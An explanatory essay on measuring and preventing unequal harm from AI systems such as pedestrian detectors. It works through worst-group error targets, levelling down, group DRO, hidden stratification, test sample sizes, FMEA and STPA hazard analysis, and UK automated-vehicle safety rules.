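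The best figures from real roads come from the United States. The Department for Transport cites Waymo research covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver, which found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists than human drivers would have had. So far, this one company's cars seem to have made pedestrians much safer rather than sacrificing them to protect passengers. The figures do not separate children from adults.

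Organisations that responded to the draft wanted it to be firmer. CIHT (2026), a professional body for highway and transport engineers, argued that automated cars should give explicit priority to the safety of pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and people on scooters and similar small vehicles. This goes beyond equal treatment because it would favour the people most likely to die in a collision. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from an association for the transport technology industry, supported the draft but asked for clear definitions, objective measurements and practical requirements for evidence. Without these, a company can't easily show that it has avoided a "disproportionate" risk.

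The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the Department for Transport's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). The government does not appear to have published a final statement of safety principles by early December. The minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) that he would submit one for approval in 2027, depending on the responses. The rest of the rules should follow in the second half of that year. The government still has to consult on the details of authorisation, where an equality impact assessment could return.

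Robotaxis may start before then under a separate permit scheme, which in London needs Transport for London's consent. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (October 2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee doubted that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's streets. It also found that the cars on trial were not wheelchair accessible, and that companies planned to run them with nobody on board to help older or disabled passengers. These problems would deny some people a service, whereas a car that failed to recognise a wheelchair in the road could injure the person using it.

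Ministers will also have to publish a yearly report on how automated cars perform. Several respondents asked the government to break down the collision figures by type of road user, and some also wanted age, disability and other protected characteristics recorded. The government has not yet chosen what to measure. The report could not show a gap like the one in the detection studies unless someone records how old injured pedestrians were and roughly how many children the cars passed safely.

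## Should the target be equal error or low enough error?

British ministers could approve different automated cars depending on what is measured. Suppose a ministry is choosing between three pedestrian detectors. Out of every 10,000 pedestrians, 9,000 are adults and 1,000 are children. Every miss is equally dangerous, and the ministry will tolerate a miss rate of up to 2%.

| | System A | System B | System C |
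|---|---|---|---|
| Adults missed | 1% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Children missed | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Average miss rate | 1.2% | 3% | 0.28% |
| People missed per 10,000 | 120 | 300 | 28 |
| Children's miss rate divided by adults' | 3 | 1 | 5 |

System A's average is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 3% = 1.2%. If the ministry applied its limit only to the average, System A would pass, although it misses 3% of children.

System B has the same miss rate for adults and children, but it is worse than System A because it misses 180 more adults and just as many children. System C is safer than System A for both groups, since it misses 18 adults instead of 90 and 10 children instead of 30. But its miss rate is a fifth of System A's for adults and only a third for children, so children are missed at five times the adult rate, compared with three times under System A.

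| Rule | What the ministry would choose |
|---|---|
| Equal miss rates | B |
| Smallest ratio between the groups | B, then A, then C |
| Lowest average miss rate | C, then A, then B |
| At most 2% for every group | Only C |
| Lowest worst-group error | C, with A and B tied |

Under the first two rules, the ministry would choose the most dangerous of the three systems. The ratio is also a fragile measure because it changes depending on whether the ministry counts detections or misses. System C detects 99.8% of adults and 99% of children, while System A detects 99% and 97%, so C's detection rates are closer to equal. C also has the smaller gap in percentage points (0.8 against 2). It looks less equal than A only if the ministry divides one miss rate by the other.

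Hardly anyone would choose System B if System C were available. The danger arises when a company has only System A and tells its engineers to remove the gap.

### Making the better-served group worse

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object to making results worse for the better-served group, or "levelling down", when nobody else benefits. Their example is a hypothetical program that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases in Black patients than in white patients. The developers first change the rating of Black patients whom the program rated low risk with little confidence to high risk. Doctors then catch more cancers but also order some unnecessary scans. Once any further change would cause too many false alarms, the developers can still close any remaining gap by moving some white patients from high risk to low risk. Doctors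 then miss more cancers in white patients, and no Black patient is better off.

Developers can make a program worse for one group without meaning to. A criterion such as equal miss rates doesn't specify what the rate should be, so a program that misses every sick patient satisfies it. Developers usually pick the most accurate model that meets the criterion. Changing the program's least confident predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups contain patients with such predictions. The most accurate way to make the miss rates equal is therefore often to lower one group's rate and raise the other's.

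Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They also cite an analysis of computer vision by Dominik Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap by lowering the average detection rate for every group. Developers often report only the size of the gap, so readers can't tell whether anyone's results improved.

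A legal settlement required Meta to reduce differences in which groups of people saw certain adverts, but did not stop it from showing the adverts to fewer people overall. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that Meta's system reduced the differences. It also raised advertisers' costs, so people saw fewer adverts for opportunities such as jobs.

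Levelling down has sometimes been a way to avoid helping a disadvantaged group. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closures in 1971. But Mittelstadt and colleagues think levelling down can be right. A college that spends heavily on men's football may be unable to afford the same for women's teams, and could fairly cut the football budget. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anybody until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry, and gay and lesbian residents saw this as support.

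Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that a developer could protest by deliberately making a model worse for the favoured group, so that nobody will buy it until it works for everyone. Doing this to a pedestrian detector would be reckless, since more pedestrians could be hit if a company bought it anyway. Refusing to release the detector would put the same pressure on the company without endangering anyone.

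### A minimum for every group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose that developers stop requiring equal rates and set a minimum standard for each group, which they call a minimum rate constraint. In the notation of Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-constrained Fairness*, the developer looks for the model with the lowest average loss that satisfies:

H_g ≤ h for every group g

Loss measures how wrong a model's answers are. H_g is the rate of harm in group g, such as the share of children the detector misses, and h is the highest rate considered tolerable. If h is 2%, only System C meets the constraint. Missing more adults never helps a company meet it, so the company has no reason to level down.

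Mittelstadt and colleagues tried the idea on a standard set of US census records used to test models that predict who has a high income. An ordinary model predicted a high income for a smaller share of women than of men. When they forced the two shares to be equal, the women's share rose and the men's fell. When they instead set a minimum share for both sexes and gradually raised it, the women's share rose until it matched the men's, and then both rose together.

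Reaching equality this way usually reduced accuracy more than forcing it did. But the researchers also tried a milder version, in which they raised the women's share only as far as the usual method had and left the men's share alone. This was more accurate than the usual method, which suggests that lowering the men's share had been unnecessary. They plotted these trade-offs for the same records they had used to adjust the model, because results on new records were noisier. A company would need to check that its minimum still held for people whose records were not used to build the model.

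Goethals and colleagues, who include Mittelstadt and Russell, raise some difficulties with the proposal. Someone has to choose h, and if missing people is harmful, it's fair to ask why h shouldn't be zero. One answer is that avoiding every miss causes other harm. A detector that reported a child in every shadow would never miss a child, but the car would keep braking for nothing and other drivers might hit it. A ministry that limits misses therefore has to limit false alarms too.

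Scarcity is another difficulty. Suppose a clinic has 100 follow-up appointments for patients who may have cancer, and it misses a larger share of cancers in one group than in another. Moving an appointment from the better-served group to the worse-served one lowers the highest miss rate, and the clinic can keep doing this until the two rates are equal. Goethals and colleagues prove that, in general, groups end up suffering equal harm when resources are fixed and the aim is to help the worst-off group as much as possible. The better-served group loses out, but its loss helps the other group, unlike levelling down that helps nobody.

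The proof doesn't apply directly to the choice between Systems A, B and C, because detecting a child doesn't leave fewer detections for adults. It could apply if a company limited its cars to a certain number of false alarms per journey. Engineers would then have to decide how many of those false alarms to accept in order to make the detector more sensitive to children.

Equality can also be disastrous when resources are scarce. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) describes ten people who each need five units of a medicine to survive, but only 40 units exist. If everyone received an equal share of four units, all ten would die, whereas giving five units each to eight people would save those eight.

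### Who bears the remaining risk

A detector can meet an error limit for every group even though most of the people it misses belong to one group. Suppose the ministry receives a fourth offer, System D, which misses 0.1% of adults and 1.9% of children, both below 2%. Per 10,000 pedestrians it misses 9 adults and 19 children, for a total of 28, the same as System C. But only 10 of the people System C misses are children. With System D, children make up about two-thirds of the people missed, although they are a tenth of the pedestrians.

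Neither the 2% limit nor the average gives the ministry any reason to prefer System C to System D. The ministry would have to look at the worst-served group or compare the groups.

Hertweck and colleagues describe the same problem in general terms. A society that wants everybody to have enough of something might say it had roughly succeeded when 95% of people do, even though the other 5% could all belong to one group. They conclude that a decision-maker should check both how close the system comes to its goal and how its failures are distributed across groups. Checking only the distribution would also be a mistake, because the failures would be evenly spread even if 99% of each group went without.

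One way to combine the two checks is to set a floor for each group and then reduce inequality above it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that this makes levelling down impossible. If cars already used System A, the ministry could refuse any replacement that missed more than 1% of adults or 3% of children, which would rule out System B. But a badly chosen measure of equality could still block an improvement. If the ministry then chose the system with the smallest ratio between miss rates, it would keep System A and turn down System C, leaving 20 more children undetected per 10,000 pedestrians.

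For a detector, it would make more sense to apply the 2% limit to each group and then choose the system with the lowest worst-group error. Under that rule, the ministry would buy System C. The fivefold ratio would still be useful, because it suggests there may be an easier way to protect children than engineers have tried so far.

### Training a model for its worst group

Engineers can also build the target into training. Ordinary training adjusts a model to reduce its average loss. If the training data has nine adults for every child, cutting the adults' average loss by 0.1 lowers the overall average as much as cutting the children's by 0.9, so the model may improve mainly on adults.

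Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied a method called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. It looks for the model whose worst group does as well as possible:

minimise over θ: the largest L_g(θ) across all groups g

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and L_g(θ) is its average loss on the training examples from group g. The training procedure works like this:

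1. Give every group an equal weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Pick a group at random, then an example from that group, and calculate the model's loss on it.
3. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η controls how fast the weights change.
4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the example, making a bigger adjustment if the group's weight is higher.
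6. Return to step 2.

For example, adults and children might both start with a weight of 0.5. If η is 1, and the model has a loss of 0.2 on an image of an adult and then 0.8 on one of a child, the children's weight rises to about 0.65. Images of children then change the model more than images of adults do. In practice, engineers use a much smaller η, so the weight shifts gradually towards whichever group has the highest loss.

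Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three tasks in which a model can be right most of the time by taking a shortcut. In Waterbirds, the model distinguishes waterbirds from land birds, but most of the waterbirds appear in front of water, so it can usually rely on the background. In CelebA, the model classifies the hair colour of celebrities, very few of whom are blond men. In MultiNLI, the model predicts whether one sentence contradicts another, and it can use words like "never" as a clue.

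| Dataset | Smallest group in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy, group DRO | Average accuracy, ordinary training | Average accuracy, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 63.7% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 47.8% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 | 66.4% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

The gains for the worst groups are large. Sagawa and colleagues call the drop in average accuracy small, but on Waterbirds the average error rate more than doubled, from 3.0% to 6.5%, while the worst group's fell from 36.3% to 8.6%. A detector trained this way could miss fewer children but more people in total, and the ministry would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

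A simpler method is to show the model equal numbers of examples from each group. This did nearly as well as group DRO on the two image tasks, but on MultiNLI it led to slightly higher error on the worst group than ordinary training did.

Group DRO can also fail. A large neural network can memorise its training examples, which brings its loss close to zero for every group and leaves no group with a high loss to concentrate on. When Sagawa and colleagues trained models on CelebA with the usual settings, group DRO reached 100% accuracy on every group in training but only 41.1% on the worst group in new photographs, the same as ordinary training. Group DRO worked once they discouraged memorisation. Penalising large values of θ raised the worst group's accuracy to 86.7%, and stopping the training early raised it to 88.3%.

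They also added C/√n_g to each group's loss, because models memorise small groups most easily. Here n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that the engineer chooses. The addition is ten times as large for a group with 100 examples as for one with 10,000, so the model has to do better on the smaller group in training. On Waterbirds this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

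Later tests were less encouraging. Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets in *Change is Hard* (2023), training more than 10,000 models. They found that existing methods helped with some kinds of difference between training and use but not others, and that improving worst-group accuracy could make other important measures worse.

The makeup of the rare group may also change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered the mix of bird species within the smallest group of Waterbirds. Most methods then did noticeably worse on their worst group, and one that had been slightly ahead on the original data lost about 34.7%. Similarly, a detector trained carefully on children photographed in summer might miss children in winter coats.

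The worst group is also not always the same one. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports that when each group had its own threshold, no group came last in more than 30% to 41% of evaluations. With four groups, chance alone would give 25%. A company that publishes only its worst-group figure could therefore report an improvement while a different group became the worst served.

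### Groups that nobody labelled

Group DRO requires engineers to know which group each training example belongs to. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that such methods usually assume someone has already identified the groups that matter. But sometimes a model fails on a type of case that its developers never thought to label separately. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

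Their most worrying example is a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. They scored it by the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with a collapsed lung above a random one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The model scored 0.87 overall, but a radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the patients it missed had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The model scored 0.94 on patients with a drain and only 0.77 on patients without one.

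About 80% of the patients with a collapsed lung in the test had a chest drain, so they dominated the overall score. They also needed the model least, because doctors had already found and treated the problem. A safety engineer would care most about the patients without a drain, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill. Few people would say that these patients suffer discrimination, and comparing results by race, sex or age might not have revealed the failure.

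Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such groups. Experts can list the important types of case in advance and label them, but they may forget one. Someone can study the model's errors for a pattern, as the radiologist did, though rare patterns are easy to miss. Software can also group cases that the model represents similarly and check whether the model does badly on any of these clusters. On the chest X-rays, 17% of the patients in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the clusters barely separated the types of case the researchers knew about.

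Newer clustering methods can expose larger gaps. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) divided chest X-rays into 15 clusters. A model was about 90% accurate on most clusters but less than 60% accurate on some. Sorting patients by recorded details such as age and sex did not reveal any group with accuracy that low, and the clusters did not match those details.

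Bissoto and colleagues found a cluster of 738 photographs of skin lesions on which another model was only 5% accurate. Of these lesions, 721 were harmless, so nearly all the errors must have been false alarms, not missed cancers. The method used the model's own predictions to form the clusters, and skin cancer was rare in these data, so any cluster made up mostly of lesions the model had flagged would contain a lot of false alarms. The low accuracy is a good reason for a doctor to look at the cluster, but it doesn't prove that the lesions have anything in common besides being flagged.

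Clustering can also miss problems with the image itself. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains that a model may fail because of small differences in how a machine took the image, which hospitals don't record. Neural networks learn to ignore these differences, so clusters based on what the network has learned may not show them.

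Even when developers have labels, they can miss a group by checking one label at a time. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) describes an imaginary population with equal numbers of blue and green people, half of them men and half women. A classifier flags every blue man and every green woman, and nobody else. It wrongly flags the same share of men as women, and of blue people as green people, so an auditor who checked colour and sex separately would find no disparity. Yet every blue man who should not be flagged gets a false alarm, and no blue woman does. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering. On four real datasets, they found that models trained to equalise false alarms for each characteristic separately often still had substantial gaps between combined groups.

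Their measure of unfairness multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population. A gap of 50 percentage points for a group that makes up 1% of people counts the same as a gap of one point for a group that makes up half. This weighting stops unreliable results for tiny groups from dominating an audit. But it makes the measure a poor guide to safety, because a small group of wheelchair users could face a very high risk and barely affect the result.

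### When the groups' data differ

A real performance gap between labelled groups can still be hard to interpret. Pfohl and colleagues showed that even the best possible model will usually perform differently across groups, and they also suggest a way to investigate why. An evaluator picks a factor that might explain the gap, then compares the groups as if that factor were distributed the same way in each.

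For System A, the factor could be how large a person appears in the image. Suppose the detector misses 5% of people who look small and nobody who looks large, whatever their age. If 20% of adults and 60% of children look small, it will miss 1% of adults and 3% of children. The evaluator then gives more weight to the small figures until 60% of the whole population looks small, as among children, and calculates the miss rate again:

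Unexplained gap = children's miss rate − everyone's miss rate with the children's mix of sizes = 3% − 60% × 5% = 0

Size, rather than age, explains the whole gap, so a sharper camera would be a better fix than more pictures of children. System A is still unacceptable, because the car misses 3% of children.

Pfohl and colleagues compared the accuracy of predictions across racial and ethnic groups in US census data. The other information in the records explained much of the difference in accuracy when a model predicted who earned more than $50,000, but less of it when a model predicted who had public health insurance.

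This kind of comparison can't distinguish a problem that no engineer could solve from one that careless engineers created. If the engineers had trained System A badly on small figures, the unexplained gap would still be zero. Somebody would have to try building a better detector to find out which kind of problem it is.

The test data can also mislead evaluators, whichever target they choose. If the people who labelled pedestrians in the test images overlooked some of the children who were hardest to see, the detector would probably miss many of those children too, but those misses would not count because the children were never labelled. The measured miss rate for children would be too low and could even match the rate for adults. Pfohl and colleagues warn that neither ordinary nor weighted group comparisons can be trusted with such data unless the evaluator makes explicit assumptions about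 which cases are missing.

### How many children does a test need?

A ministry that sets a limit for every group needs enough people from every group to check it. Suppose testers show a detector n children and it misses none. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

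After testing 100 children without a miss, the testers can say only that the miss rate is probably below 3%, because a higher rate would produce a perfect result less than 5% of the time. To show that the rate is below 1%, they need to test about 300 children without a miss, and the same number from every other group. If they picked pedestrians at random and a tenth were children, they would need to test about 3,000 people to include 300 children.

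Many medical studies have too few patients in each group to show that the error rate is low enough. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a model on hip fractures, and it missed none of 192 moderately displaced fractures and none of 169 that had broken into several pieces. But the upper bounds on the miss rates are about 1.6% and 1.8%, so these results don't rule out a miss rate above 1% for either type.

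The 3/n rule also works only if the detector makes no mistakes in the test, and even a good detector may make some. System C misses 1% of children, which is within the ministry's 2% limit. Proving that it meets the limit without a single miss would take a test of about 150 children, and System C would pass that test only about 22% of the time. A larger test could allow some misses. With 1,000 children and up to 12 misses allowed, System C would pass about 80% of the time, while a detector that missed 2% would pass less than 5% of the time.

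The number of groups grows quickly when testers combine characteristics. Ten yes-or-no characteristics, such as whether a person is a child, partly hidden or out after dark, make 1,024 possible groups. Testing 300 people from each would take more than 300,000 trials. With so many groups, some unsafe ones would also pass by luck. If 20 groups all had a miss rate exactly at the limit, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one would pass.

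A model's score on a small group can be unusually high or unusually low by chance. Roller and colleagues tested an intensive care model whose precision-recall score was 0.77 for Hispanic patients and 0.62 for white patients. But Hispanic patients were only 3% of the data. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the patients to see how much the scores varied, they found no significant difference between the two groups.

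The 3/n rule also requires independent trials. Three hundred frames from a video of one child are closer to one trial than to 300, because whatever makes the detector miss the child in one frame will probably still be there in the next.

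## Can hazard analysis find unequal harm before it happens?

Testers can measure how often a detector misses children only if they have a detector to test and think to compare children with adults. Safety engineers usually start earlier, with a hazard analysis. They work out on paper how a system could hurt somebody, ideally before anyone builds it, and then change the design. Two widely used methods can reveal unequal harm, but neither has a step that requires analysts to consider who would be hurt.

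### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) since the 1940s. They divide a product or process into parts and work through each one:

1. List what the part is supposed to do.
2. List the ways it could fail, called failure modes.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Identify the cause and score how often it is likely to occur, from 1 to 10.
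5. Identify the checks that might catch the failure and score how hard it would be to detect, from 1 to 10.
6. Multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number.
7. Decide what to do about each failure, starting with the highest numbers.

With invented scores, an FMEA of a pedestrian detector might include these two rows:

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
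|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses a pedestrian | 10 | 3 | 3 | 90 |
| The detector misses a child | 10 | 5 | 8 | 400 |

Both rows describe the same software. The second has a higher occurrence score because the detector misses children more often. It also has a higher detection score, because a company that reports only an average miss rate would probably not notice this difference. If the engineers wrote only the first row and acted only on numbers above 100, they would not change the detector.

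Adding the second row helps only if the engineers score how likely the detector is to miss a given child, not how many children it misses in total. Fewer pedestrians are children than adults, so the total would make the problem look small.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, showed the method to 30 people who manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. Several said the step on effects should specify whom a failure affects. They also doubted they could score such risks. One said that a serious concern might be 10% or 90% likely, and nobody would know which. These were first impressions from interviews of about an hour, and the participants had not tried the method on a real product.

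### System-theoretic process analysis

Accidents can also happen when every part works as its designers intended. The engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find such cases by studying how people, software and machines control one another. For a car with a pedestrian detector, the steps might go like this:

1. The analysts list losses, meaning things that people value and could lose. One is the life or health of somebody outside the car.
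2. They describe the hazards that could lead to those losses. One is that the car is approaching a child it has not detected, too fast to stop.
3. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, and what information comes back. The software controls the brakes and receives images from the camera. A manager decides whether to release the software and receives test reports.
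4. They look for unsafe control actions. For each action, they consider what would happen if someone or something failed to take it, took it when it was dangerous, took it too early or too late, or stopped it too soon or continued it too long. The software might fail to brake for a child. The manager might release it before anyone has measured how often it misses children.
5. They look for causes, called loss scenarios. The training images may have included few children, or the manager's test report may have given only an average.

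The analysts then turn the causes into requirements. The company might have to collect more images of children, report the miss rate for children separately and make its cars drive more slowly near schools.

If the analysts wrote "pedestrian" instead of "child" in the second step, they would still find many problems, such as slow brakes and poor detection at night. They might require the detector to miss no more than 2% of pedestrians. But a detector that misses 1% of adults and 3% of children could pass, because its average across all pedestrians could be 1.2%. The manager's report would look complete, and nobody would have a specific reason to slow the cars down near schools.

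Similarly, a hospital might write the hazard as "a patient is short of oxygen and the staff don't know". It might then buy louder alarms and probes that don't slip off. If the hazard specified a patient with dark skin whose oximeter reads too high, the hospital would also ask the manufacturer for test results by skin tone and order blood tests sooner when a reading seemed doubtful. Analysts who didn't know about the racial gap might still have found this hazard by listing everything that could affect the light between the sensor and the blood, but only if they thought of skin pigment.

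In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted STPA for AI and tried it on three systems, including software that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. They list three hazards for its use in a hospital: the doctor misunderstands the software's output, wrongly diagnoses sepsis and prescribes antibiotics, or diagnoses sepsis too late. None of these hazards refers to differences between babies. Unequal treatment comes up only in their analysis of how developers build the model, where they warn that tuning it for overall accuracy could make it treat some subgroups of patients unfairly, though they don't specify which.

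A practice example in the same guide, about the COMPAS reoffending score, lists the hazard that the data might not cover specific racial groups. COMPAS was already well known for its racial disparities, whereas the sepsis software had no such reputation. Analysts may therefore tend to name a group in a hazard when they already know it is at risk, which would limit how much unequal harm they can predict.

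The sepsis example also shows what STPA can add to a fairness test. Rismani and colleagues point out that the model could pass a test on its own even if doctors trusted its alarms too much or misread them. Their diagram changes depending on whether doctors may ignore the software or must follow it.

### Trying the methods on an image generator

In an earlier study, *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied FMEA and STPA to software that generates images from text. They interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such software and held workshops with 15 artists who used it. They then analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the image model with filters, and using the finished product. They spent about 10 to 12 hours on each analysis and found more than 50 possible failures and hazards.

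Some of these would affect groups unequally. A filter meant to remove text in other languages might also remove new English words, or words that only certain social groups use. The software might then serve artists from those groups badly. A filter built around one group's idea of acceptable content could work poorly for another group. STPA also found problems inside the company, such as the ethics team sending its requirements to the product team too late to build the right filter.

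It is hard to tell how much of this came from the methods. Rismani and colleagues followed the standard steps and added none about social harm. But several of them had worked on *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, a review of such harms, and they showed a list of harms to the artists at the workshops. No second team looked for problems without FMEA or STPA, so there is nothing to compare their results with. They checked their findings against published research. That check can show that a hazard is plausible, but not that the analysis prevented any harm.

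### A hazard analysis for fairness

*Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) adapts preliminary hazard analysis, which engineers use before they have a detailed design, so that analysts have to look for unfairness. The analysts map a process and the people and software involved, then look for possible unfairness at each step. They rate the impact and likelihood of each hazard and propose changes to the process. A high-impact hazard counts as a medium risk if it rarely occurs and as a critical risk if it is built into the process.

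Analysts can also rate a hazard's impact as "none" if they think the difference in treatment is intentional and justified. They must still record the hazard, but it needs no remedy. This is sensible when a job requires a particular skill. But one participant in an early trial suggested that a preference for graduates of high-ranking universities might also be intentional, and an employer could use the "none" rating to excuse a preference that shuts out poorer applicants.

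Broccia and colleagues tested the method on hiring at two organisations, an international manufacturer with about 2,000 staff and a school of a Swiss university with about 150. Two researchers analysed each process independently and then compared their findings.

| | Manufacturer | University school |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards both researchers found | 7 | 6 |
| Hazards only one researcher found | 8 | 8 |
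| Total | 15 | 14 |
| Share of the process affected | About 27% | About 17% |

Eight types of hazard appeared at both organisations. For example, reviewers might prefer applicants whose backgrounds resembled their own, and tired reviewers might judge later applications differently. At the university, applicants might have an advantage if they practised with the language model that the interviewers used to write questions.

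More than half of the hazards were found by only one researcher, which suggests that others remain. Ecologists use a similar overlap to estimate how many animals live in an area:

Estimated total = (number the first person found × number the second person found) / number both found

At the manufacturer, one researcher found 9 hazards and the other found 13, with 7 in common, so the estimated total is 9 × 13 / 7, or about 17. At the university it is 9 × 11 / 6, also about 17. They probably missed at least two or three hazards in each process. The true number could be higher, because the formula assumes that the researchers search independently, and two people who know the same method are likely to overlook the same things. The university's staff pointed out that the analysis left out informal arrangements outside the official hiring process.

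None of the 29 hazards mentions women, older people, disabled people or any ethnic group. This makes sense because a preference for familiar backgrounds will hurt different people in different offices. But a manager checking the process for unfairness would still have to decide which groups' results to compare.

The staff accepted most of the hazards but not every proposed remedy. The manufacturer's representative called it "super realistic" that a CV's format could influence reviewers, but refused to introduce a standard form because it would feel too impersonal. Broccia and colleagues caution that they consulted three managers and human resources staff but no job applicants, that neither organisation had tested the remedies, and that the risk ratings still need calibration. They also developed the method and carried out the analysis themselves. Their study covers only hiring, so it is not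 direct evidence that the method would find a hazard like the oximeter's.

### Failures that start in the organisation

Fairness researchers often look for the cause of a failure in the data, while AI safety researchers often look for it in the objective. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, argue that both approaches can miss the organisation around the model. They compared three of the problems in the 2016 research agenda with real cases.

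Before the Tempe crash, Uber had a way to check on its test drivers, but managers rarely used it. Raji and Dobbe overstate the official finding when they describe the company's inadequate safety culture as the cause, since investigators put the driver's inattention first. In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the car failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have braked, but investigators found that he relied too heavily on the automation.

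The third case is IBM's Watson, on which a Texas cancer centre spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws blocked access to patient records, so Watson learned from guidelines and published studies. It could not adapt when a new drug, tested on only 55 patients, changed how doctors treated some lung cancers. This case is weaker evidence about accidents, because the centre dropped Watson before doctors trusted it enough to use it on patients. None of the three cases compares groups, but the first two show that a company can have a safeguard and still fail to use it.

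*Unsafe at any AUC* draws similar lessons from older disasters. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had warned that cold weather made a launch more dangerous, but managers went ahead. The paper attributes such disasters to underestimated risks, bad incentives, constant hurry, suppressed bad news, too much trust in individual parts, and a habit of leaving operators to take the blame.

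Its example of an underestimated risk in AI is the software that predicted patients' medical costs and so underestimated how ill Black patients were. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that predicting costs would cause it. STPA might have helped, because analysts have to write down the assumptions built into a controller about the thing it controls. Here, the assumption was in effect that people who cost less are healthier. Someone who saw that written down could have asked which patients cost less for other reasons.

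*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applies the same approach to the *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts had published the month before. Dobbe objects that the report equates safety with the reliability of a model. Pilots fly safely with imperfect weather forecasts because they get new measurements and know how to react. Face recognition that works perfectly can still help a government persecute a minority.

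This is a good argument against certifying a model as safe without knowing how people will use it, but not a reason to stop measuring the model's errors by group. Unlike a pilot, who can often see that the weather has changed, a nurse may have no sign that an oximeter is wrong. The hospital has to know which patients need a safeguard before it can design one.

### Safety cases, incident reports and recalls

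A company can use a hazard analysis to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. A safety case covers unequal harm only if it includes claims about specific groups. For example, a carmaker might claim that its car is safe enough around pedestrians, and support this with a smaller claim that the detector misses no more than 2% of them. A test with an average miss rate of 1.2% would support the smaller claim, but the same test could disprove a claim that the detector misses no more than 2% of children, because the miss rate for children may be higher than the average.

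*Unsafe at any AUC* recommends appointing critics to challenge such claims. A critic could ask why the carmaker had not separated children from adults. But critics need independence, information and some power over the decision. In experiments, people who only played devil's advocate had little effect on their teams. Sincere objections can fail too, as when the Challenger engineers opposed the launch and were overruled.

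Incident reports cover harm that has already happened, and how much they reveal about the victims depends on the form. The US form for medical device problems has spaces for a patient's age, sex, race and ethnicity, but not skin tone, which matters more for an oximeter. The form US regulators introduced in 2021 for crashes involving automated cars had a field for whether the car had hit a pedestrian or a cyclist, but not for that person's age.

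Even a complete form doesn't help if nobody notices that an oximeter was wrong, because nobody will file a report. Investigators also need to know how many people in each group faced the danger. Because airbag investigators recorded the victims' ages, they could see that children were dying, and researchers could then compare the death rates.

A recall notice describes a defect, the models that have it and the repair. Since every owner gets the same repair, a recall can help a badly served group without anyone mentioning the group. But a regulator usually needs a defect or a broken rule before it can order a recall, which is why the airbags that killed children led to a new standard instead. When software is recalled, the update can improve average results but make them worse for one group, so the company would have to repeat its tests for each group after every update.

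### What hazard analysis can leave out

Rismani and colleagues advise analysts to draw the boundary of a system around things its designers can partly control. This makes the analysis useful to the designers but tends to exclude the history behind unequal harm. For example, the developers of the medical cost software could have made it predict illness instead of cost, but they could not have changed why Black patients received less care.

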